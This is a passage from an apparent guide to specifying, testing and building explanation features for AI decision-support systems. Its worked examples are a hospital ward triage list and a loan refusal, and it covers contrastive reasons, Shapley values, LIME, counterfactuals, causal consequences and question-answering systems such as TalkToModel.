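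The hospital interviews suggest how much this matters. Six of the nine clinicians asked how to bring a patient's risk down, but the designers at IBM mentioned only three questions about how a different input would change the output, and didn't rank such questions highly. The designers also repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom, whereas four clinicians raised it unprompted. This comparison shows why a supplier's own list of user questions is weak evidence, though the two groups were small and worked on different products, so it can't show that designers usually guess wrong. Miller (2017) similarly complains in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about good explanations, although their expertise makes them poor judges of what helps a layperson.

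A third list reverses the direction of the questions. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Questions*, propose ten types that a system could put to the user, to make her think before she accepts its advice. They combined the question bank with a scheme for Socratic questioning and a classification of educational goals. Their types cover:

- the information about the case, and whether it is complete
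- the relevance of the data that most influenced the advice
- the dataset behind the model
- whether the advice follows from the data
- alternatives to the advice
- the user's own assumptions
- the preferences of people such as the patient
- the consequences of following the advice
- changes that might make a better outcome possible
- the model's rules and thresholds.

For example, a record may give the number of a patient's earlier spinal operations without their dates or locations, both of which affect whether another operation would work. A question about this could prompt the surgeon to find out. Fischer and colleagues hope that such prompts will reduce over-reliance, but they haven't tested them, so a buyer has little reason to require all ten. The list is still useful for finding gaps, because it covers consequences and the patient's wishes, which the question bank's nine types largely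 omit. A specifier can reword these prompts as questions for the system and check whether users want to ask them.

### Why this patient rather than that one

When a doctor asks "Why is she first?", the right answer depends on what the doctor expected instead. Miller reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology and concluded that people generally ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, even if they leave the second part unspoken. He calls the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

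People tend to ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil, since people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity, but they agree on this point. A surprising ranking is also when a doctor most needs an answer. Miller reports three kinds of contrast, and a doctor may use any of them. She may ask why the patient in bed 4 is at high rather than medium risk, why that patient is ahead of the one in bed 9, or why that patient is first now after being tenth at noon.

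To answer such a question, the system must find the difference between the two cases. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), following the philosopher Peter Lipton, requires the answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, and applies this to AI models. Suppose the ward's model adds up points for each patient as follows.

| | Bed 4 | Bed 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
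| Breathing rate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Age | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| Falling blood pressure | 14 | 0 | +14 |
| Oxygen level | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| **Total** | **72** | **62** | **+10** |

A feature attribution for bed 4 would rank breathing rate first, but both patients get 30 points for that. The difference that answers the doctor's question is blood pressure, which is falling in bed 4 but not in bed 9. Two complete lists of factors side by side would include this difference but leave her to find it. Finding the difference takes more work when the model doesn't simply add points, and the result may be only approximate.

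The system also has to identify which foil the doctor has in mind. Miller suggests that systems might infer it, for instance from where the user is looking. On a ward, it is simpler to let her tap two patients' names. If she taps only one, the system can compare that patient with the next one on the list. For a comparison with noon, the system needs the earlier readings and scores, so the contract has to require the supplier to store them. Sometimes the foil is the doctor's impression that the patient looks well. The system has no record of that impression, but it can show her which readings conflict with it.

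Contrasts also help the tester choose cases. *Contrastive Explanation* points out that people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow and not a magpie than why it is a crow and not an emu. The tester should therefore compare patients who are close together on the list, where the system is more likely to give an unhelpful answer, rather than the first and last patients.

### What to show before anyone asks

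A doctor with thirty patients can't ask about all of them, so some answers have to be on the screen already. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a way to decide which in 2014, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. It builds on an account of situation awareness in which a person perceives what is around her, understands it, and anticipates what comes next. The model has three corresponding levels of information about a system:

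1. what the system is doing or proposing, and its goal
2. why, including the constraints it took into account
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

On the ward, the first level would be the ranked list, the second would be the main reasons for each patient's position, and the third would be each patient's estimated chance of getting worse in the next few hours.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the effect of adding levels in an experiment published in 2016. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle from a computer, and for each mission a program recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with the first level alone, eight with the first two, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the program's recommendation wrong.

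As the researchers added levels, participants performed better, trusted the program more and found it more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase. This suggests that extra information need not slow users down, but the program was wrong in 37.5% of missions, which gave participants good reason to check it. A nurse whose system is nearly always right may stop reading the reasons. The levels were also cumulative, so the results can't show whether expected outcomes would help without the reasons. The experiment also didn't test answers given on request, because the information at each setting was already on display.

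The interviews at IBM suggest also dividing the information by when users need it. Designers there said that users ask about training data and the meaning of the output early in their use of a system, but ask why they got a particular result throughout. One designer of a medical imaging product added that doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted. The hospital prototype divided the information in a similar way. It displayed the risk, its uncertainty, the main risk factors and possible actions, and put the facts about the training data in a window that opened on hover.

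How often users ask a question shouldn't be the only basis for setting requirements. If a blood pressure reading is nine hours old, the doctor may not know to ask about it. The system should show which readings are missing or outdated without being asked, even if nobody mentioned them in the interviews. Under EASA's objectives, the company works out what each output needs, so a buyer who wants this feature has to specify it.

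### Writing a requirement that can fail

Each question kept after sorting needs a source for the answer, a time limit, a level of detail, a rule for when the system must reply that it cannot answer, a record, and a pass mark. The table shows six requirements for the ward's system, whose users are the duty doctor and the nurse in charge. All the figures are invented.

| Question | Source of the answer | Time and detail | "I cannot answer" when | Pass mark |
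|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why is this patient first? | Each reading's contribution to her current score | On screen unasked; up to three reasons, with the value and time of each reading | A required reading is missing or over four hours old; name it | In 100 stored cases, every value and time matches the patient's record, and the reasons pass a separate test of faithfulness |
| 2. Why is she ahead of him? | Both patients' contributions at the same moment | 2 seconds; the one or two largest differences | The scores are too close for the system to separate | In 100 pairs of neighbours, names the largest difference at least 98 times and never cites a factor that contributes equally to both |
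| 3. What has changed since noon? | Stored readings and scores | 2 seconds; old and new values | No score was stored for that time | 100 of 100 answers match the log |
| 4. What if this reading is wrong? | New run of the model with the value the user enters | 5 seconds; new score and position | The value is outside the range the model was built for | 100 of 100 answers match an independent run |
| 5. What happened to patients with scores like hers? | Hospital records of earlier patients | 5 seconds; how many in 100 got worse within six hours | Fewer than 500 comparable patients | In records kept back for testing, the actual rate is within 3 percentage points of the stated one for each score range |
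| 6. How reliable is this for patients like her? | Test results from this hospital, by age and main illness | 5 seconds; missed cases and false alarms per 100 patients | Fewer than 200 patients in the group | Every figure matches the approved test report |

The same record rule applies to all six. The system stores the question, the answer, the readings it used, the model version and the time, so an investigator can later see what the doctor saw. A tester can check this by retrieving fifty answers one month after users received them.

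Doctors want to know what will happen if this patient waits, but the fifth requirement is deliberately narrower. Earlier patients may have waited because they looked well to the staff, so their outcomes could make waiting seem safer than it is for this one. Unless the supplier has better evidence, the system should report the past rate and reply that it can't predict the effect of a delay. The sixth requirement covers a question from clinicians in the hospital study, who asked which patients the system works worse for. The team there displayed each prediction's uncertainty instead, because its engineers doubted that general descriptions of the model's limits would be useful. That helps a doctor interpret one patient's score, but it doesn't show whether the system tends to miss sepsis in the elderly.

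The tester should also ask questions that the system has no way to answer, such as whether the patient took her tablets at home. To pass, the system might have to correctly decline to answer all fifty of fifty such questions. Without this test, a system could pass all six rows and still invent answers to questions they don't cover.

A system that gives wrong answers 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 of 100 independent tests, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05, so a hospital that can't accept that error rate needs more test cases. The time limits should be based on the observed rounds, and the pass marks on the harm a wrong answer could do.

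The hospital team listed "Increase my confidence to use the AI system" among its users' requirements. Testing for this could be worse than having no test, because a supplier could pass by giving persuasive explanations of bad advice. The hospital should instead measure whether users can tell when the system is wrong.

Correct answers can also fail the people they are meant for. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts standard explanations of a credit decision, including feature attributions. In nine questionnaires and six interviews, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Simkute likewise concluded from a review of research that professionals reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. The ward's requirements therefore need one more test, with people who had no part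 in writing the answers. For the second requirement, the tester could show twenty of the ward's doctors and nurses ten answers each and ask which reading put one patient ahead of the other. If the hospital sets the pass mark at 180 correct replies out of 200, it should also check who made the mistakes, since all twenty allowed mistakes could come from the newest nurses.

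## Producing reasons and stating consequences

The ward's software could easily identify the largest difference between two patients because its example model added up points. For the many models that work differently, the supplier has to choose a method for producing reasons. Each method explains something slightly different, so a buyer should know which one the supplier chose before approving the wording on the screen.

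A small invented loan model makes the differences visible. It estimates the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment:

log-odds = −2 + 0.04 × (debt ratio − 30) + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.1 × (years in job − 5)

The debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes to debt payments. The model counts payments missed in the past two years. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 50%, which means log-odds above 0. One applicant has a debt ratio of 45, two missed payments and one year in her job. Her log-odds are −2 + 0.6 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 0.6. Her risk is 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%, so the bank refuses her.

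### Models that people can read

A loan officer can check that sum by hand. The explanation can't disagree with the computation, because it is the computation.

Traditional credit scorecards work in a similar way, but with categories. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe how a lender gives each category a value based on how common it is among defaulters compared with other borrowers, then multiplies that value by a fitted coefficient. Using 85% of a credit limit therefore gets the same value in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent late payments. The officer can get an accurate account of the scorecard's arithmetic, but can't learn from it whether heavy borrowing is more worrying for this applicant than for another.

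A rule list, such as the three CORELS rules, applies the first rule that fits the case. The reason for its advice is that rule, plus the fact that no earlier rule applied.

A *generalized additive model* replaces each straight-line term with a curve:

log-odds = b + f₁(debt ratio) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years in job)

In an additive model, risk might rise slowly up to a debt ratio of 35 and steeply after that, and the officer could read the applicant's contribution off a graph. Some versions add surfaces for pairs of factors, so that debt can count for more when the applicant has held a job only briefly. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable if they are simple enough, but many aren't. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that common methods learn such jagged surfaces that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they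 know. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a single lopsided hill. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. A buyer should ask to see the curves, because calling a model additive doesn't guarantee that anyone can read them.

### The main reason depends on the comparison

In the loan example, the formula implicitly compares the applicant with a reference person who has a debt ratio of 30, no missed payments and five years in the job. By that comparison, missed payments seem to be the main reason for the refusal, since they contribute 1.6 of the points. Using a different reference person could change which factor appears to be the main reason.

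| Factor | Applicant | Contribution against 30, 0, 5 | Contribution against 20, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 45 | 0.6 | **1.0** |
| Missed payments | 2 | **1.6** | 0.8 |
| Years in job | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total difference in log-odds | | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Debt is the largest factor when the comparison is with the second person. Both columns are correct, and both use the same model. The reference serves as Miller's foil, the alternative that the person asking has in mind.

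The data don't determine which reference to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables rarely contain a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attribution fundamentally. American credit law also leaves the choice open. The official commentary on Regulation B, in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed, or for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. Two lenders with identical models could therefore lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

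In simulated credit records, Sudjianto and Burakov found a case where the main reason for declining an applicant changed with the comparison group. The applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. When they compared the applicant with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, late payment contributed 1.87 to the log-odds and card-type borrowing contributed −0.07. When they instead used the narrowly passing applicants whom the model treated as most similar, all of whom had paid late at some point, the contribution of late payment fell to 0.61 and that of borrowing rose to 1.14, making borrowing the main reason. They chose this case for its large shift, so it doesn't show how often the main reason changes.

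Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for a reference close to the approval line. A refusal letter explains why the lender refused rather than approved, so it should show the applicant where she fell short of qualifying. Comparing her with an ideal borrower wouldn't show her that. The two reference people in the table have risks of about 12% and 17%, so neither is close enough to the approval line. Whatever reference the bank chooses, the specification should fix it and the explanation should state it, for example "compared with applicants we narrowly approved".

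### Sharing out a joint effect

In the loan model, each factor's contribution is the same whatever the others are. In most complex models it isn't. Software then usually relies on the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. Starting from the reference person, the software switches one factor at a time to the applicant's value and records how far the output moves. It does this for every possible order of switching and averages the results. For n factors, the share of factor j is

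φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other factors. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j, and the second is the change in output from switching j once those factors have been switched.

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists four conditions that only this division satisfies: the shares add up to the whole difference, two factors that always contribute the same get equal shares, a factor that changes nothing gets zero, and when two games are combined, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games. These are reasonable rules for dividing a total, but they don't guarantee that the factor with the largest share is the most useful one to tell someone about.

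In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. If the software switches to the short history first, the log-odds don't change, and switching to heavy use then adds 4. In the opposite order, the short history adds 4. Each of these two factors therefore averages 2, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the usage figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the usage figure is a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

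Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone wouldn't completely solve the problem. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would be listed. A specifier can require both a list of the factors' shares and a list of the single corrections that would have reversed the decision.

The factor that Shapley values rank as most important can also depend on whether they explain the same model's probability, log-odds or accept-or-reject decision (Kumar and Chandran, 2021, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*). This happens in the loan model. Starting from the first reference person's values, the risk rises above 50% only when the applicant's debt ratio and missed payments are both substituted. If the software explains the refusal itself, it therefore gives those two factors half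 the credit each and gives none to her single year in the job, although that factor added 0.4 to the log-odds.

Switching factors separately can also create people who couldn't exist, such as a borrower who owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit and uses 20% of it. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by switching the balance, limit and percentage used as one block. When that block has a large share, however, the lender can't tell from it which of the three to put in the letter. Blocks also save computation. Six blocks require 64 runs of the model for each reference person, whereas 30 separate factors would require more than a billion, so software for large models has to estimate the shares.

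LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, works differently. Górski classes it as a surrogate method, because it builds a simpler model around the complex one. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the complex model f on each copy z, and gives the copies closest to her the greatest weight w(z). It then looks for the simple formula g that minimises

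Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + a penalty for the complexity of g

LIME gives the coefficients of its local formula, g, as the reasons. With very close copies of the loan applicant, the coefficient for missed payments would be about 18 percentage points of risk per payment. Removing one missed payment actually lowers her risk by nearly 20 points, because the true relationship is curved and the local formula is straight. The gap is harmless here but can be much larger in a model with sudden jumps. Using copies that differ more from the applicant would also change the coefficient. LIME describes how sensitive the output is near this applicant, whereas Shapley values divide up the difference between her output and someone else's. A loan officer can't tell which of the two a bar chart shows unless the chart is labeled.

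### The smallest change that would alter the output

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing anything up. The software looks for the smallest change to the applicant that would have led to approval, which is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 50% and x′ being possible

Here x is the applicant as she is, x′ is an altered version of her, f is the model's estimate of risk, and d measures the size of the change. Someone has to decide how many years in the job count as much as one missed payment in d. Suppose the bank counts a change of one missed payment, ten points of debt ratio or five years in the job as one unit.

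| Change to the applicant | New risk | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 45% | 1.0 |
| Seven years in the job instead of one | 50% | 1.2 |
| Debt ratio of 30 instead of 45 | 50% | 1.5 |

All three changes would lead to approval, because the bank refuses only applicants whose risk is above 50%. The smallest change is one fewer missed payment. This is worth telling her because she may know that the bank recorded a missed payment wrongly, but she can't go back and pay on time. If the bank rules out changes to the past, the software will recommend staying in her job for six more years. This is poor advice, because both missed payments will drop out of the count within two years. By then, with three years in the job and the same debt ratio, her risk would be about 23%. The calculation didn't account for this because it changed one factor and held the others constant.

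Górski distinguishes an ordinary counterfactual from actionable recourse, which tells the person what to do, such as cancelling a credit card. To provide it, the supplier has to specify which inputs people can change, in which direction, and how long each change takes. It also helps to offer several options, since a change that is small by the bank's measure may be hard for the applicant. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses Shapley values to find changes that involve few inputs, which are easier to follow than ten small adjustments.

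A bank can fully check a counterfactual by rerunning the model with the changed inputs. The result holds only for that version of the model and that approval cut-off, so a letter to an applicant shouldn't promise approval next year.

### Similar cases and statements of confidence

Doctors and lawyers often justify a decision by comparing it with earlier ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the nearest-neighbour method as the standard example of a model that works this way. It finds the past cases most similar to the new one and predicts from their outcomes, so the cases it displays are its reasons. If another kind of model made the prediction and the software looked for similar cases afterwards, those cases are only illustrations, and the screen should label them that way. For models built from many decision trees, the software can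 at least use the model's own measure of similarity, by counting the trees that put two people in the same final branch.

Past cases have a further weakness in lending, because a bank normally learns whether people repaid only if it approved them. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, 8.7% of all applicants defaulted, compared with 3.3% of those an earlier policy had accepted. Unless the software matches an applicant closely to past borrowers, its examples may make her look safer than she is.

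A statement of confidence helps the user decide how much weight to give the advice, though it isn't a reason for it. The figure of 65% expresses uncertainty about whether this applicant will default. It is *calibrated* if about 65 in 100 people with that score do. The bank may also be uncertain about the 65% itself. Suppose that before the bank introduced the cut-off, it lent to 20 people with similar scores and 13 of them defaulted. A standard 95% interval runs from 43% to 82%, so the true default rate could be above or below the cut-off. With 130 defaults among 200 people, the interval would be 58% to 71%, and the officer could be fairly sure that the rate for such applicants is above the cut-off.

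Some newer models produce a range for each case directly. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for tabular data that estimates 999 points along the distribution of a numerical outcome. A hospital system could use these estimates to report that a stay will probably last between three and eight days. Any such range is reliable only if the new case resembles the data behind the model, so the system needs a separate warning for cases that don't.

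### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Much of this is unnecessary if a readable model predicts well enough. Rudin thinks one usually does for tabular data, and older evidence supports her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. It recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then moving on to an additive model, and measuring the improvement at each step.

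No single kind of readable model can be relied on to predict best. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. The two best at predicting quantities were explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't help to predict which would be. A lender therefore has to try several on its own records. Billa and colleagues didn't include opaque models, but they report that an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, focused on additive models, found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

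Recent leaderboards show how strong opaque models have become. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a continuing contest on 51 datasets that they selected by hand from 1,053. They rank models by Elo, the rating system from chess, with an ordinary random forest fixed at 1,000. A model with a 400-point lead should win on about 91% of datasets. Cheng and colleagues report standings for 99 methods, in which TabAbax comes eleventh with 1,676 points. It ranks behind several other *foundation models*, which learn from huge numbers of artificial tables before they see the user's data. TabAbax's lead of 676 points over the random forest, which is itself opaque, implies that it would beat that model on about 98% of datasets.

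Elo records how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that ranked applicants slightly better on every dataset would have an enormous lead, even if a bank might never notice the difference. Erickson and colleagues also included only datasets that one can fairly split at random, which leaves out the lender's problem of predicting next year's defaults with data from last year's economy.

Readable methods can perform better than the plain linear models that Erickson and colleagues include as a simple baseline. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but adds that boosted decision trees generally beat neural networks there. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable, which outperformed older readable models on nearly all the datasets tested.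 It matched XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on two datasets and was slightly worse on three.

The evidence suggests that the most accurate opaque models often beat older readable ones, but their advantage over the best readable ones is smaller or uncertain. A buyer can measure this advantage by asking the supplier to test both kinds of model on the buyer's own records and report the difference in the number of correct decisions. If the opaque model classifies 0.5% more applicants correctly, it prevents 50 errors in every 10,000 applications. The buyer can then ask whether officers using the readable model would catch more than 50 of its errors.

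### What the model would output and what would happen

Suppose the refused applicant borrows from her brother to pay off her credit card, and her recorded debt ratio drops to 30. The model's estimate falls to 50% and the bank approves the loan, as the counterfactual stated. But she owes as much as before and may be no more likely to repay. The counterfactual was true, but it described only the model's output, not her finances.

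A model learns which facts accompany default. To state a consequence, one has to know what happens when somebody changes a fact, which researchers call an *intervention*. In an invented bank, half the borrowers are under financial stress, for instance because they have lost work. Of these, 30% default, and 5% of the others do. Card balances have no effect on default, but 80% of people with high balances are under stress, compared with 20% of those with low ones. The default rates are then:

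- high balance: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
- low balance: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

A model given only balances would correctly predict risks of 25% and 10%. But an adviser would be wrong to conclude that paying down the card cuts the risk by 15 points, because paying it down wouldn't cut the risk at all.

Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar result in a simulation. They removed the direct effect of instalment debt on default, so that changing the debt could no longer affect whether someone defaulted. The debt's average contribution to the evidence against declined applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because people with such debt also tended to have other signs of stress.

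A heart-risk calculator's output doesn't show which risk factors doctors can usefully treat. People with more HDL cholesterol in their blood have fewer heart attacks, so many calculators report a lower risk when a doctor enters a higher HDL level. Drug companies developed medicines to raise HDL, but in a trial of about 15,000 patients that Philip Barter and colleagues reported in 2007, more patients died with torcetrapib than without it. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which may explain the deaths. In 2012, however, Gregory Schwartz and colleagues reported that another drug, dalcetrapib, had raised HDL without reducing heart attacks or strokes. The same calculators also use blood pressure, and trials have shown that lowering it does prevent strokes.

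Predictions also depend on how people were treated in the past. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that models trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. These patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A program that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

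The same problem arises with advice about where to put a patient. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system under development for coordinators who must decide which patients can leave a full intensive care unit. The system predicts indicators such as how much longer each patient will stay. A short predicted stay suggests that a patient is recovering, but the coordinator can't tell from it what would happen to that patient on an ordinary ward tonight.

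#### Where a consequence can come from

A supplier can support a statement of consequences in three main ways. The first is a causal model, which sets out what affects what and uses past records to estimate the size of each effect. If the invented bank had recorded financial stress, it could compare borrowers with the same level of stress and weight the results by how common each level is:

P(default | do(balance)) = Σ P(default | balance, stress) × P(stress)

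The word "do" means that somebody sets the balance, rather than the bank just observing it. The answer is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% for both high and low balances, so the apparent benefit disappears. The method works only if the bank has recorded everything important that influences both the balance and default, and nobody can prove that from the records alone.

The term "interventional" in a product description can mislead, because it has two meanings. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that "interventional" Shapley values draw the missing inputs independently of the known ones. This is an operation on the model's inputs and needs no knowledge of causes. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses the same word for explanations of a causal process in the world, which do need such knowledge. A buyer who sees the term should ask the supplier what causal assumptions, if any, the explanations rely on.

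A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions, because people are assigned at random to get the treatment or the changed loan terms. It estimates the average effect for the people who took part. If a bank tested debt restructuring on its existing customers, the result might not hold for applicants it had always refused.

Simulation suits cases where people understand the mechanism well. A program that recommends diverting a flight can calculate fuel use and arrival times from the route, the wind and the aircraft's known performance. A lending program can't simulate a borrower's next two years in the same way.

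The system should state the uncertainty of a consequence separately from the confidence of its prediction, because the two are different. In an invented trial, 400 borrowers restructured their debts and 28 defaulted within a year, compared with 40 of another 400 who didn't restructure. The loan officer's screen might read: "In a one-year trial with existing customers, 7 in 100 defaulted with restructuring and 10 in 100 without it. The true effect could be anything from 7 fewer defaults per 100 to 1 more. The trial included nobody with a risk above 50%." The officer learns what the bank compared, over what period, how large the effect might be, and that it may not apply to the person in front of her.

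A simulation can give a range of outcomes by running many times with different winds or patient characteristics. That range doesn't account for errors in the simulator, so the supplier should also report how often past outcomes fell within the simulator's stated ranges. Where there is no causal model, trial or simulation, the system can still report the model's output for the changed inputs if it is labelled "the score would change to 45%" and not "your risk would fall to 45%". If the user asks what would actually happen, the system should reply that it cannot answer.

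## Building a system that answers follow-up questions

A loan officer may learn that a refused applicant would have been approved with one fewer missed payment, and then ask whether a lower debt ratio would also have changed the decision. The bank's system has to interpret her question, compute the answer and put it into words accurately. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a clear answer to a different question from the one she asked.

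### From the question to the answer

Suppose the refused applicant's file is open and the officer types "And if her debt ratio fell to 30?" The system needs to:

1. recognise the type of question, here a "what if"
2. tie it to this applicant and to the earlier turns of the conversation
3. choose a computation, here a new run of the loan model with one input changed
4. run it on the version of the model that produced the refusal
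5. put the result into words
6. state the limits of the answer, for example that it describes the model's estimate and not the applicant's finances
7. store the question, the answer and everything in between.

The first step, recognising the type of question, doesn't always need a large language model. *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing* (2025) introduces *Compass*, a collection of such questions in five languages. A small model trained for the task recognised question types in Compass about as well as large models did, and did better in Chinese, German and Telugu. A hospital whose nurses type in several languages should therefore test each language separately.

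The second step is hard because people leave out information the system needs. The officer didn't mention missed payments or years in the job, so the system has to get these values elsewhere. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for filling such gaps. The system checks whether it has every value the computation needs, searches the earlier turns for any that are missing, and asks the user for any it can't find.

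The same procedure lets the language model answer from its general knowledge when it classifies a question as needing no computation. This is harmless if the officer asks what a debt ratio is, but if she asks how the bank treats late payments, no computation or document will support the answer. A buyer should require the system to block or label such answers.

### Four questions about one refusal

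The officer first asks why the bank refused the loan. The system recognises a "why" question and compares the applicant with the reference person who had missed no payments. It answers that the model estimated a 65% risk of default, above the bank's limit of 50%, and that the applicant's two missed payments raised the estimate most, followed by her debt ratio and her short time in the job.

The officer next asks a similar question, "Why didn't we approve her, then?", but now wants to know what kept the applicant from being approved, so the system searches for the smallest change that would have led to an approval. It replies that if she had missed one payment instead of two, the risk would have been 45% and the bank would have approved the loan. The officer checks the payment record and finds both entries are correct.

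She then asks what would happen if the debt ratio fell to 30. The previous answer introduced an imaginary applicant with one missed payment, and the system mustn't carry that change over, or it would report a risk of 31%. With the two payments that the real applicant missed, the log-odds are −2 + 0 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 0, which is a risk of exactly 50%. The bank refuses only above 50%, so it would have approved her. At a ratio of 31, the risk would be 51% and the bank would have refused her. The answer should repeat all three inputs so that the officer can see which applicant it describes.

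A result exactly on the line is also a good test of the fourth step. Computers store numbers such as 1.6 and 0.4 in binary, with tiny rounding errors. In standard double precision, adding the terms in the order of the formula gives about 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 0. A program that refuses applicants whose log-odds exceed 0 would refuse this one, while a program that first converts the log-odds to a risk would get exactly 50% and approve her. If the supplier wrote separate code to answer questions, its answers could differ from the bank's decisions, so the system should call the bank's own decision program.

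The officer's last question is "So if she pays off her card, is she more likely to repay us?" The system has to decline, because the bank's records don't show what happens when somebody lowers her debt ratio. If it only declined, the officer might treat the 50% from the previous answer as a forecast, so the system should also explain why it can't answer.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, built a program that does this for decisions about credit-card limits. For each kind of explanation, it stores the purpose, how the software produces it, and the conclusions it can't support. When a question goes beyond the explanation on the screen, the program tells the user, gives the reason, and offers another explanation that contains the answer. Their interviews with nine people suggest why stating the limits matters. Participants who had drawn an unsupported conclusion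 from one explanation often kept it after seeing a second, because nobody had told them that the first couldn't support it. In a later experiment with 316 people, stating the limit helped, and adding the second explanation helped more.

Explaining the model would not be enough to answer the officer's last question. The system can still tell her what kind of evidence would answer it, such as a trial of debt restructuring, and whether the bank has any such evidence.

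### A fixed menu of questions

In the simplest design, the officer chooses from a menu. For example, she selects "What if", picks the debt ratio and enters 30. For each item, the system runs one computation and inserts the results into a prepared sentence. The system doesn't interpret any language, so it can't misread her question, although she may choose the wrong item. A tester can compare the results for every item with an independent run of the model.

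The supplier has to foresee each question, and the officer has to recognise hers in the menu. Explicit rules can make such a system more flexible. Berman developed a rule-based framework for explanatory dialogue from recorded human conversations. It includes responses to questions that have no available answer and to questions that rest on a false assumption. For example, if the officer asks why age counted against the applicant and the model doesn't use age, the system should say so. Berman still lists rigidity among the framework's limitations.

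### Free questions and a separate model

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets users type whatever they like but uses a fixed set of computations to answer. A language model translates the question into a short program. The officer's third question would become three commands: select this applicant, set the debt ratio to 30, and predict. A separate component runs the program on the predictive model, and templates turn the result into sentences. Other commands retrieve the group of people or the operation from an earlier turn, so the user can ask "What if they were twenty years older?" The researchers found that the commands could express 30 of the 31 core questions in the question bank by Liao, Gruen and Miller.

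While the language model writes a program, the system blocks every continuation that would break the rules of the command language. Every program is therefore grammatical, but it may still answer the wrong question. To measure how often the model translated questions correctly, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and had online workers reword them. The researchers counted a translation as correct only if it matched the right program exactly.

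| Dataset | All questions | Questions with a structure absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| German credit applications | 63.5% | 44.6% |
| COMPAS records | 66.4% | 24.1% |
| Diabetes patients | 76.8% | 51.2% |

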